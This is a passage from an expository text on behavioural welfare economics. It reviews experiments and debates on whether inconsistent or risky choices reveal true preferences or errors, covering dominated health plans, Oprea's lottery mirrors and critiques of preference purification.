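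Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule either leaves more options unranked or sometimes overrules a choice that it has accepted as valid. The disadvantage of their rule is that one contrary choice is enough to cancel a ranking. Suppose Norma understands her options every time, and picks an apple over a pear in 99 settings and the pear in one. The relation then doesn't rank the two fruits. In their own example, a man chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. They accept that taking nothing could be best for him, because he chose it from the full range, and that strawberry could be best, because he chose it when the decision was less overwhelming.

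### The two methods compared

Bernheim applies his method to Köszegi and Rabin's coin. An experimenter first asks the bettor factual questions to check whether she misunderstands probability. The experimenter then gives the coin's two sides new names in each round, such as "cats" and "dogs", without telling her which is which. The odds haven't changed, but she can no longer think that one side is due. If she failed the factual questions, Bernheim counts only her bets on the renamed coin.

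Köszegi and Rabin can learn more from her original choices than Bernheim can. They infer that she prefers blueberries from the deals that the gambler's fallacy influenced, while Bernheim would discard those choices. Renaming the coin wouldn't show him which berry she prefers, because she would then see both deals as an even chance and be indifferent between them. He would have to offer her a direct choice between blueberries and huckleberries.

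In return, Bernheim needs to know less about her. Köszegi and Rabin have to know how her false belief affects her choices, but Bernheim only has to show that she misunderstands the bet and observe what she chooses when she understands it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists can sometimes work out which options a confused person thought they had, but suspect that in most cases nobody yet understands people's thinking well enough to do this.

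The methods can also give different answers. Suppose she correctly says that tails has an even chance after six heads, but still names 0.55 as her highest price. Köszegi and Rabin's method implies that she believes tails is more likely, unless she has an odd preference about coins. Bernheim's definition requires evidence of a misunderstanding, which her correct answer doesn't provide, so her bets on the original and renamed coins might both count, leaving a range of values for the bet. Renaming the coin can't show which explanation is right, because if she enjoyed betting against a streak, she would also stop once she could no longer recognise one.

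Some cases suit only Bernheim's method. Suppose Norma has taken a physics test and would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passed. Nobody knows her true chance of passing. She may also value money more if she passes, because she wants to celebrate, or if she fails, because she wants to console herself. Köszegi and Rabin's first two steps therefore don't work. Bernheim suggests asking her what share of her science tests she has passed in the last three years. If she says 70% when the true figure is 90%, and would pay $80 after being reminded of it, her original offer was too low. If she turned the ticket down at $70, she would lose $10 of value by her own better-informed judgment. This method corrects only the errors that somebody thinks to look for, and it assumes that the reminder informs her without pressuring her.

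In the childbirth example, the woman may have understood the relevant facts both times. Köszegi and Rabin would then need further evidence to decide between their two theories. Bernheim could count both choices but would have to leave the two kinds of birth unranked.

Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi used the second method in 2015 to test whether teaching people about compound interest helps them choose investments. In a simplified version of their design, one investment is $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and the other pays $24 in 15 days. Both pay about the same, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 23.97. If a man would pay less for the first investment and also fails a test on compound interest, he has probably misjudged its value, so his offer for the second can serve as the standard. The lessons improved people's knowledge and made them value the first kind of investment more highly,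 as someone who underestimates compounding should. But overall their decisions were no better, because they had responded to the motivational parts of the lessons and not to the explanations.

### Employees who chose to pay more

Health insurance provides a test outside the laboratory, because some plans cost more than others however much care a person uses. Economists call such plans *dominated*. Suppose two plans differ only in their premium, the price of the plan, and their deductible, the amount an employee pays for care before the insurance starts to contribute. One has a deductible of $1,000. The other has a deductible of $500, but its premium is $600 a year higher. The lower deductible saves at most $500, so an employee who chooses it ends up at least $100 worse off over the year, and $600 worse off if she needs no care.

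Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied such choices in *Choose to Lose* (2017). A large American company let 23,894 employees choose from 48 health plans that differed only in premium and in how they split the cost of care between employee and insurer. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a high one. Most employees still chose a dominated plan, at an extra cost equal to 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to do so, and most employees did not switch to a cheaper plan the next year.

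An economist usually can't judge someone's choice of insurance without knowing how likely they think they are to fall ill. But the dominated plan costs the employee more whether she stays healthy or not, so neither her beliefs about her health nor a fear of large bills can justify choosing it. An economist who assumed that the employees understood their plans could not explain these choices by any ordinary attitude to risk.

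Another possible explanation, besides a misunderstanding, is that an employee with 48 plans to compare reasonably decided that the search wasn't worth her time. To test this, Bhargava and colleagues had people make hypothetical choices from much shorter menus. Dominated plans were still popular, so the size of the menu was not the main reason people chose them.

Some employees may have disliked high deductibles for reasons other than cost. Someone who knows that she would put off seeing a doctor to save money might pay extra for a plan that makes visits cheaper at the time. The economist would then have omitted something she cared about from the options, as with Norman's irritation at the restaurant. But in the experiments, fewer people chose dominated plans when the researchers made the costs clear. This suggests that most of those who chose them were not knowingly paying for a low deductible.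 The result is close to the evidence that Bernheim's second condition requires, but the experiments used hypothetical choices by other people, which are weaker evidence than new choices by the same employees would have been.

A shortage of cash is harder to rule out. An employee with little savings may be able to afford another $50 a month in premiums but not an extra $500 bill in January. If she knew the bill was coming, choosing the lower deductible would be like borrowing $500 and repaying it over a year at an interest rate of about 35%. That is expensive, but some people borrow on similar terms. She would also pay the extra premium in years when she didn't need care, so the plan makes most sense for someone who expects to fall ill and can't borrow more cheaply. Low-paid employees chose dominated plans more often, which fits this explanation but would also fit a poorer understanding of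 insurance.

Employees may also have relied on the usual rule that better cover costs more but saves money for people who need a lot of care. This rule often fails in American workplaces. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that at about half of firms the high-deductible plan is the better financial choice across a wide range of health needs, with expected savings typically over $500 a year. They suggest that employers can create such prices unintentionally by passing on the difference in average costs between the plans. People who need more care tend to choose the low-deductible plan, which raises its average cost and so its premium.

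If people choose dominated health plans mainly because they misunderstand them, they might be expected to make other costly financial choices too. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines these plan choices together with employees' failure to claim employer contributions to their retirement savings, using 2014 to 2017 records from a large public university and a survey of its employees. A dislike of deductibles could not explain the unclaimed contributions, but a poor understanding of benefits could explain both choices. So could a shortage of cash, because employees usually have to save some of their own pay to receive the employer's contribution.

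## Experiments on whether risky choices show preferences or errors

Most risky choices are harder to judge than choosing a dominated health plan, which costs more whatever happens. Someone who takes $19 instead of a 90% chance of $25 gives up $3.50 on average. They may dislike the one-in-ten chance of getting nothing, or they may have misjudged what the gamble is worth. Since 2024, economists have debated an experiment that tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk and changing as little else as possible.

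### Lotteries and their riskless mirrors

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes hold $25 each and 10 are empty. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside, which gives a 90% chance of $25. Under the mirror rule, the experimenter adds up the money in all the boxes and pays one hundredth of the total, which is 0.9 × $25 = $22.50 for certain. This is the lottery's *expected value*, the average it would pay over many draws.

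For each set of boxes, participants went down a list of choices between the boxes and a sum of money that rose by $1 per row. The row where they switched to the money showed what the boxes were worth to them. Someone who switches at $19 for the lottery may dislike risk, but switching at $19 for the mirror means preferring a certain $19 to a certain $22.50, which no attitude to risk can justify.

Oprea looked for two patterns that earlier researchers had often found in experiments with lotteries. In the *fourfold pattern*, people overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and pay too much to avoid a small chance of losing but too little to avoid a large one. In *loss aversion*, they turn down an even chance of winning or losing unless the win is much bigger than the loss. Both patterns are central to prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel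 Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and that losses affect them more than gains.

Both patterns also appeared in the mirrors. The 184 people in the main version each valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. A mirror with −$10 in half the boxes and $14 in the other half pays $2 for certain, yet a loss-averse participant would rather have had nothing. People who showed the patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is how people would behave if the patterns came purely from feelings about risk.

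Oprea tested 673 people in all, some of them in other versions of the experiment. Making the arithmetic easier changed the results little. With university students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Oprea inferred that the patterns come largely from shortcuts people take when something is hard to value. If so, the patterns reveal little about anyone's taste for risk, and economists should not build them into policy. People may still have such tastes, but he concluded that the prices they put on lotteries are unlikely to reveal them reliably.

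### Participants who misread the boxes

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Before valuing the lotteries and mirrors, participants had answered questions about how each pays, and 75% made at least one error. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

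In a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn described two ways confusion could have produced the original result. Some people probably took the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have stopped paying attention and switched somewhere near the middle of the list. On a list from $0 to $25, random answers average about $12.50, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25, worth $2.50 on average, and far too little for a 90% chance, worth $22.50. Careless answers therefore look like the fourfold pattern. They would also create a correlation between lotteries and mirrors, because the same people would answer carelessly on both.

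About 21% of participants gave answers that make no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount. About 3% did so in earlier studies.

Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the reanalysis had changed the statistic as well as the sample, because the critics reported medians and he had reported means. Among people who made no errors on the questions, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task he checked. If 60 of 100 people value the $22.50 mirror correctly, 30 say $15 and 10 say $24, the median is $22.50, but the mean is $20.40 because most of the errors are too low.

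The two sides are partly answering different questions. Most people who understood the task did not value mirrors wrongly, and the median is the better guide to that. The mean shows that people's errors went in one direction on average. But the list has far more room below $22.50 than above it, so careless answers would produce the same pattern, and 12.4% of the people who made no errors on the questions still gave incoherent valuations.

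Oprea also objected to using the questions as a measure of confusion, because he had designed them as training. People could guess until they got each answer right, and by the last question about mirrors the share who made an error had dropped by more than half. He argued that errors on the questions mostly show a lack of effort. If the errors came from mistaking mirrors for lotteries, they should be associated with stronger patterns only in mirrors, but they were associated with stronger patterns in lotteries too. This is a good reply to the idea that people mixed up the two rules, but it doesn't address the point about careless answers, which would affect both mirrors and lotteries.

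A simple choice between two options avoids the problem with the list. Someone who chooses at random between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25 will take each half the time, which looks like no preference. George Wu, one of the critics, ran a test of this kind and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently. But Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical simple choices for lotteries and mirrors, so the result may depend on how clearly the instructions explain the mirrors.

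### Whether an irrational preference is still a preference

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show the same patterns but disputes what Oprea inferred from this. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from the standard theory "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not think the patterns were confined to risk, since they based them partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature. On this view, finding the patterns in riskless mirrors supports prospect theory.

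Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, while many economists use it for whatever ranking the person's choices reveal. According to Wakker, Kahneman and Tversky had already said that lottery valuations show errors instead of preferences in Oprea's sense. In the other sense, the claim is false, because a mistaken valuation still reveals a preference.

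This objection matters more for prospect theory than for goal inference. Wakker and Oprea agree that the patterns are a poor guide to what people should get. An observer inferring a particular person's goals still has to find out whether that person turned down a gamble because they disliked the risk or because they misjudged the gamble's value.

### Choices that someone could improve

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of finding out whether risky choices show preferences or errors, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner would have chosen differently, given the same information as the person, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to work out the best option.

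A choice can be improvable without being a mistake. An employee who looks at only five of her company's 48 health plans may be right that finding the best one isn't worth an evening. Her choice is still improvable, because a planner who could compare all 48 without effort would pick a better plan for her. Bernheim and colleagues prefer the broader term "improvable" because observers can rarely tell whether a shortcut was worth taking. Bernheim's earlier definition of a mistake was narrower and required evidence that the person had misunderstood something.

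They divide a decision into parts that can each go wrong. Let X be the available options and I the person's information. F(· | x, I) gives the probabilities of the results of option x, and u measures how good those prospects are by the person's own standards. The best choice is the x in X that makes

u(F(· | x, I))

as large as possible. A *characterization failure* means that the person has the wrong options or the wrong probabilities in mind, like Norma, who thought that the box of pears held bananas. A *judgment failure* means that the person applies standards other than u. An *optimization failure* means that the person has the options, probabilities and standards right and still doesn't pick the best option.

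Roughly, characterization failures violate the premise that people understand their options, and optimization failures violate the premise that they choose competently. An official who shows that soda drinkers underestimate the risks to their health, for example, has found a characterization failure. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgment failure. Bernheim made a similar argument earlier about direct judgments, such as Norma's liking for apples.

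Optimization failures, in which people don't choose the option that best fits their preferences, can exist but are hard to detect. A person who dislikes risk may find it tiring to work out how much they dislike a gamble, and may take the option with the higher average payoff instead. The risky choice would then be an error by their own preferences, even though they understood the gamble perfectly.

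### Three tests of the same gambles

The experiments used choices such as $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half the choices and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about expected value would take the sure amount half the time. Taking it more often shows *small-stakes risk aversion*.

In other choices, both chances were a fifth as large, for example a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. This is like having a one-in-five chance of facing the original choice, so the standard theory of rational choice under risk implies that people should choose the same way. But they take the safer option less often, which economists call the *common ratio effect*. Each choice also had a riskless version with a right answer, such as choosing between $23 and 0.8 × $30, which is $24.

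**Checking what people understood.** Before choosing, about two-thirds of the 999 people in the main experiment filled in a table of the chances and prizes for each option. They got 11% of the tables for gambles wrong. The patterns remained without those choices. People took the sure amount more often when their tables were correct (75%) than when their tables were incorrect (67%), and the common ratio effect was also larger (15 percentage points versus 8).

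In the riskless choices, people with correct tables chose the larger amount 97% of the time, compared with 65% for people with incorrect tables, so the tables helped predict errors. But the test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices, which were made by people whose tables were correct. Some of them may have distrusted their own arithmetic, since they tended to avoid the option they had to calculate. The test probably misses more errors with gambles, because people can misunderstand more things that a table doesn't cover.

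People who had not yet seen the tables rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. If a rating below 50 marks a choice as improvable, this test picks out 11% of the choices between gambles, about as many as the tables did. But people took the safer option in only 43% of the choices rated below 50, compared with 78% of the rest, and the common ratio effect was reversed. By this test, the people who do not avoid risk are the ones making errors.

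In a follow-up, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they had been less than fully confident in their choices. For half of the gambles, a top-rated reason was that they couldn't be sure what their chosen option would pay, which is true of any gamble, even a wise one. People gave top ratings to reasons that implied a better choice was possible, such as having used a shortcut they doubted, for 22% of gambles and 52% of riskless choices.

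Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the follow-up with 206 people and added a question. Among those whose main reason was the uncertain payment, 74% said they meant that it made them unsure which lottery they preferred, and the rest meant only that they didn't know how much they would get. So most people seem to have understood a question about confidence as a question about their decision. But people can be unsure and still choose well. If someone doesn't know exactly how much they dislike risk but does the best they can with what they know, a planner with the same information could not do better. Enke and Graeber agree that confidence is not a reliable way to detect errors in general, and suggest that many odd choices reflect people's imperfect information about their own tastes rather than errors or unusual tastes.

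**Matching patterns.** The third test is Oprea's. If a pattern in gambles also shows up as errors in a similar riskless task, the observer treats the gambles as improvable too. At first this test seemed to count against caution, because people favoured the "safe" option in both. The similarity weakened when people filled in the tables before choosing. It also weakened in a later experiment that used Oprea's way of presenting the boxes, especially with a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk:

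| Condition | Gambles: safe option chosen | Gambles: common ratio effect | Riskless: "safe" option chosen | Riskless: same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tables before choosing | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Tables before choosing | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Oprea's presentation | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Oprea's presentation with reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

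Caution about gambles hardly changed between conditions, while apparent caution about riskless options nearly vanished. The tables help explain this. In 12% of riskless tasks, people described at least one option as risky, and in those tasks they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the others. They seem to have applied a real dislike of risk to options that had none. With the reminder, people still chose the smaller amount 27% of the time, but these errors no longer looked like risk aversion.

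If the argument about effort is right, and carelessness makes people both fail comprehension questions and choose cautiously, then people who pass should be less cautious about gambles. But in the experiment with Oprea's presentation, people who made no errors took the sure amount slightly more often than the others, 81% against 75%. In the riskless tasks, the people who made no errors took the "safe" option 49% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have.

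The experiment does not settle what happened in Oprea's study, because Bernheim and colleagues tested different patterns and used simple choices instead of price lists. Random answers produce the fourfold pattern on a price list, but not the appearance of risk aversion in a simple choice. Some of Oprea's participants may therefore have made real errors about lotteries that this experiment could not have reproduced.

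The three tests conflict because they pick out choices for different reasons, two of which often have nothing to do with error. Low confidence picks out people who took a gamble and know they might lose. Pattern matching counts against people who avoid gambles and mistake a sum for a gamble. The tables pick out people who misread the options. This is closer to what an observer wants to know, but the tables miss people who made other errors.

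### Being wrong in either direction

Suppose Carla stops reading halfway through Oprea's experiment and answers $12 to every question. An economist who takes her answers at face value will record that she would pay $12 for a 10% chance of $25, and will mistake her error for a love of long shots.

Suppose Ben is offered either $23 or an 80% chance of $30. He reads the offer carefully and takes the $23, because he hates the thought of leaving with nothing. Later he is offered either $23 or "0.8 × $30", which is a certain $24, but he mistakes it for another gamble and takes the $23 again. An economist who sees that the two choices match will attribute both to the same error. Only the second choice was an error, so a planner who corrected both would force Ben to take a gamble that he had understood and refused.

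Bernheim and colleagues think that false positives, like Ben's case, are more serious than false negatives, for two reasons. First, economists can combine several tests, so one test may catch an error that another missed, but a test that wrongly removes a sound choice takes away evidence of what the person wants. Second, if officials use the test to overrule choices that people made freely, the principles of classical liberalism call for a high standard of proof.

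The second reason applies only when someone may overrule a person's choice. An economist who only wants to know how much people dislike risk has no such reason to prefer one kind of error to the other. Missed errors matter even to a cautious official, because Carla's $12 stays in the data and distorts the estimate of what people like her want.

Another approach is to let people judge their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and pointed out any conflicts. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed that study and repeated part of it with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence for only two of them that people consider a violation a mistake.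 The independence rule, which people appear to break in the common ratio effect, was not one of the two. People may think their choices are fine, or they may not see the conflict even when someone points it out.

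## Whether a true preference lies behind inconsistent choices

Correcting for a person's mistakes reveals what they want only if they would have a definite preference without those mistakes. Many behavioural economists assume that they would. They reconstruct what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treat the result as the person's true preference, an approach called *preference purification*. Critics reply that in many cases there may be no such preference. This doubt is more fundamental than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that behaviour alone can't identify an agent's goals but assumes that the agent has some.

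### Mugs, snacks and energy tariffs

In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, so both groups had the same options. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. One explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and only the sellers thought of giving up the mug as a loss.

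In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that the difference looks irrational, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They find the same problem in a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon picked unhealthy snacks more often. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't show which snack a worker should have picked.

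In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest tariff because the pricing is complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that an economist can reasonably call such choices mistakes.

An observer can rank the tariffs without relying on the customer's judgement, by assuming only that people would rather pay less for the same thing. The dominated health plans were similar. The only ranking available for the mug is the student's own, which changed between the two versions of the question. An observer could rank the snacks by how healthy they are, but the worker also cares about taste, and the observer has no outside measure of how much each should count.

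### The inner rational agent

The argument against purification has six steps:

1. People's choices sometimes depend on things that seem irrelevant to their interests, such as where a cafeteria displays the cake.
2. Purifiers treat this as error. They define a person's true preference as what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
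3. This preference can serve as a standard only if it doesn't also depend on where the cake is.
4. Purifiers want to respect the person's own judgement, so the true preference can't simply copy an outside ranking, such as one by price or healthiness.
5. The person must therefore have a hidden capacity for reasoning that would produce one consistent ranking if nothing interfered with it.
6. Psychology does not describe any such capacity, and correct reasoning may not be enough to select one ranking.

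Infante and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect such true preferences to exist. They call the capacity in step 5 an *inner rational agent*, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists don't literally believe in such an agent, but Infante and colleagues argue that purification makes sense only if people work as though they had one.

Slow, reflective thinking, which many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking, is a natural candidate for the inner agent, but it may not be able to make every decision by itself. Automatic thinking evolved earlier, and reflection may have developed to support it. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* adds that in the most credible explanations of inconsistent choices, responding to cues is an integral part of deciding. If so, removing the cues' influence would not reveal an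 underlying preference.

The lack of a psychological account does not prove that the capacity is missing, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that even perfect reasoning might not settle the matter.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. By the purifiers' definition, Joe truly prefers what SuperReasoner would choose.

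SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula combined these into a single answer, he could calculate it, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and if his reasons leave the question open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by acting on that feeling. His choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do.

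If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference, perhaps arbitrarily, to fill any gap in Joe's. The invented preference would tell us very little about Joe, because he didn't form it himself.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to develop the standard theory of rational choice under risk, once had to repair his own preferences. In 1954 he described his answers to two questions from the economist Maurice Allais:

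- Would you rather have $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing?
- Would you rather have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million?

Like many people, Savage first preferred the certain $500,000 and then the 10% chance of $2.5 million. Write u for the value he puts on a prize, and let winning nothing have a value of 0. By his own theory, the first answer implies

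u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million) + 0.89 × u($500,000),

which simplifies to

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million).

Savage's second answer implies the reverse. To resolve the conflict, he asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he changed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues object that Savage only added a third choice to the two that conflicted, then trusted it more than those two. Another person might have kept the second answer and changed the first. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that someone with these preferences can become consistent by being either more or less cautious, and suggests that often no psychological fact determines which change is truer to them.

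To correct such answers, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 to fit prospect theory to a person's answers and then replace the distorted weights with the real probabilities. But it is unclear what error this corrects. Fiona, in Köszegi and Rabin's example, had a false belief about a coin. People who answer Allais's questions choose as if they had a false belief, but that doesn't show that they have one, because they have just read that the chance of winning nothing is 1% and would presumably say so if asked.

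The formula may still be useful. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor change the answers to fit a consistent model, an adjustment they call *regularisation*. They compare it to a model of unemployment that assumes every job seeker has one home, although some have two and others none. That assumption makes the model usable without showing how many homes each person has, and regularisation likewise makes the answers usable without uncovering a true preference. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, also argues that the concepts of true preference and bias have no empirical basis here.

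### Finding a preference without an inner agent

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) disputes the criticism. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these attitudes that Joe would prefer fruit if he were rational, without supposing that he contains a second, wiser reasoner. On this view, Joe's preference is a hidden fact that an observer can discover, and his purchases are only part of the evidence. A friend who wants to bring him dessert should find out what he says and regrets at other times.

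*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply with almost the same title, adds detail to Joe's story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, yet believes that life needs some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. Saying that Joe knows what he really wants when he is at the mirror gives one context priority over the other. Asking him which context represents him better may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

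Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, compares several ways to decide which choices reflect a person's welfare and proposes one that relies on people's own statements. This method would run into the same problem if those statements, like their choices, changed with the context.

Hausman also suggests observing people's choices under unbiased conditions. But experimenters get different answers from two methods that both seem neutral. Someone asked to choose between two options may pick one, but put a higher price on the other when asked separately how much money each is worth.

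Hausman's case is strongest when the evidence is consistent across situations. If Joe regretted the cake even while queuing for it, he would be much more like a customer on the wrong energy tariff. The regret he feels when he looks in the mirror is weaker evidence if it disappears at lunchtime.

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, develops Hausman's position by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. *Procedural rationality* means reaching one's attitudes by a correct process of reasoning, as the inner agent would. *Structural rationality* requires only that a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they arose. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if they were structurally rational but their attitudes were otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones.

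Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to her, but intends to take the cake. Her attitudes conflict, but they would be consistent if she intended to take the fruit. This definition of a true preference doesn't require a hidden reasoner inside her, because it describes what her attitudes would be if the conflict were removed.

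But she could also become consistent through a different single change, giving up her intention to stay healthy. Beck suggests that this would probably conflict with her attitudes in many other situations, but he accepts that ties can remain. He would break them with general knowledge, such as that good health usually benefits people.

Beck also has to explain why preferences that the agent doesn't have should matter. He answers that they can be good evidence of what would benefit her, even though her welfare does not consist of satisfying them.

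Both answers are more useful for judging what is good for the woman than for inferring her goals. Health benefits most people, but that doesn't show that she would keep her intention to stay healthy if she noticed the conflict. An observer who infers her goals from this benefit is making a normative assumption and should say so. Without that assumption, the observer has no reason to favour either of the two candidates for her purified preference.

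### Wants that leave a choice open

Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences, but denies that this lets economists measure what an inconsistent person truly wants. In one example, someone is choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
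| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she always prefers the flat that is better in more respects, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. She has good reason to break this cycle, because an estate agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could keep taking her money. But her wishes for space, a short commute and nature may not determine which preference she should give up.

Thoma's *precision fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that one particular preference is already right for a person just because they ought to settle on a precise one. Parents have to name their baby, for instance, but that doesn't mean they already truly prefer a particular name.

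Vague desires cause a similar problem. Suppose a tenant wants tasteful fixtures, and a long row of flats runs from tacky to tasteful, each differing from the next by something as small as a door handle. The tenant may be indifferent between any two neighbouring flats but clearly prefer the last flat to the first. To be consistent, the tenant must prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row, but the desire for tasteful fixtures doesn't determine where.

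An observer can still learn a lot about what such people prefer. The flat hunter, for example, would presumably take a larger flat that was also closer to both work and nature. But where her wishes don't settle the choice, there is no further preference to discover. Thoma warns that economists who fill this gap tend to use their own values, for instance by assuming that people really want the healthier snack.

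Another response is that a true preference may depend on context. One day Joe may see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and the next day as "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". His choices are then inconsistent only to someone who treats the cake as the same option in both places.

Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists need not give up true preferences for this reason, but must establish why a choice depends on context before correcting it. If Joe took the cake because it hid the fruit from view, he may have lacked information. If he saw both and the cake looked more appealing at the front, he may have got what he wanted. An observer who accepts this view must include the context in any goal they infer, and can't assume that the goal applies in another cafeteria. They must also limit which details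 of the context count, as with Sen's dinner guest.

### Rankings that people make when asked

Economists usually explain inconsistent choices by saying either that a person has one true ranking and applies it imperfectly, or that the person has several rankings that compete or take turns. Bernheim finds a third explanation more convincing. He might be worried about money, pleased about his work, enjoying a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He weighs these things against each other only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what has his attention.

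If this is right, a person who usually chooses consistently weighs things up in similar ways on different occasions, and need not be consulting a stored ranking. Economists can still model people as if they had true preferences, but Bernheim regards such preferences as fictions if taken literally.

An observer who agrees with him should often report a range of values. Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and at $7.12 as a seller, and understood the options both times. (The experiment used different students as choosers and sellers, so it doesn't show that any one person would do this.) The mug is then worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her under Bernheim's unambiguous choice relation. Unlike a margin of error, this range need not contain a true value, and observing more choices might widen it. To predict whether she will take $5 instead of the mug, the observer has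 to know whether she will be choosing or selling.

Infante and colleagues consider Bernheim's method similar to purification, although it doesn't require the choices it keeps to agree.

### Valuing opportunity instead

*The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposes a way to judge economic arrangements that doesn't require people to have coherent preferences. It values people's opportunities to get things they might want, whatever they then choose. By this standard, a cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit is better for Joe than one that offers only fruit, even if nobody can say which he prefers. Sugden also describes an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers, and shows that it meets the criterion in equilibrium.

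More opportunity can still leave someone feeling worse. Norman, the dieter who is irritated by turning down tempting food, might enjoy his lunch more with a shorter menu. *Taking psychology seriously* raises the related objection that people need certain capabilities, as well as opportunities, to feel in control of what they do. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends giving opportunity priority over welfare, including over people's sense of control. *The view from manywhere* instead emphasizes a person's ability to confront their own conflicting judgements about what is good for them. Joe, for example, might think about the mirror while he is in the cafeteria, and about the cafeteria while he is at the mirror.

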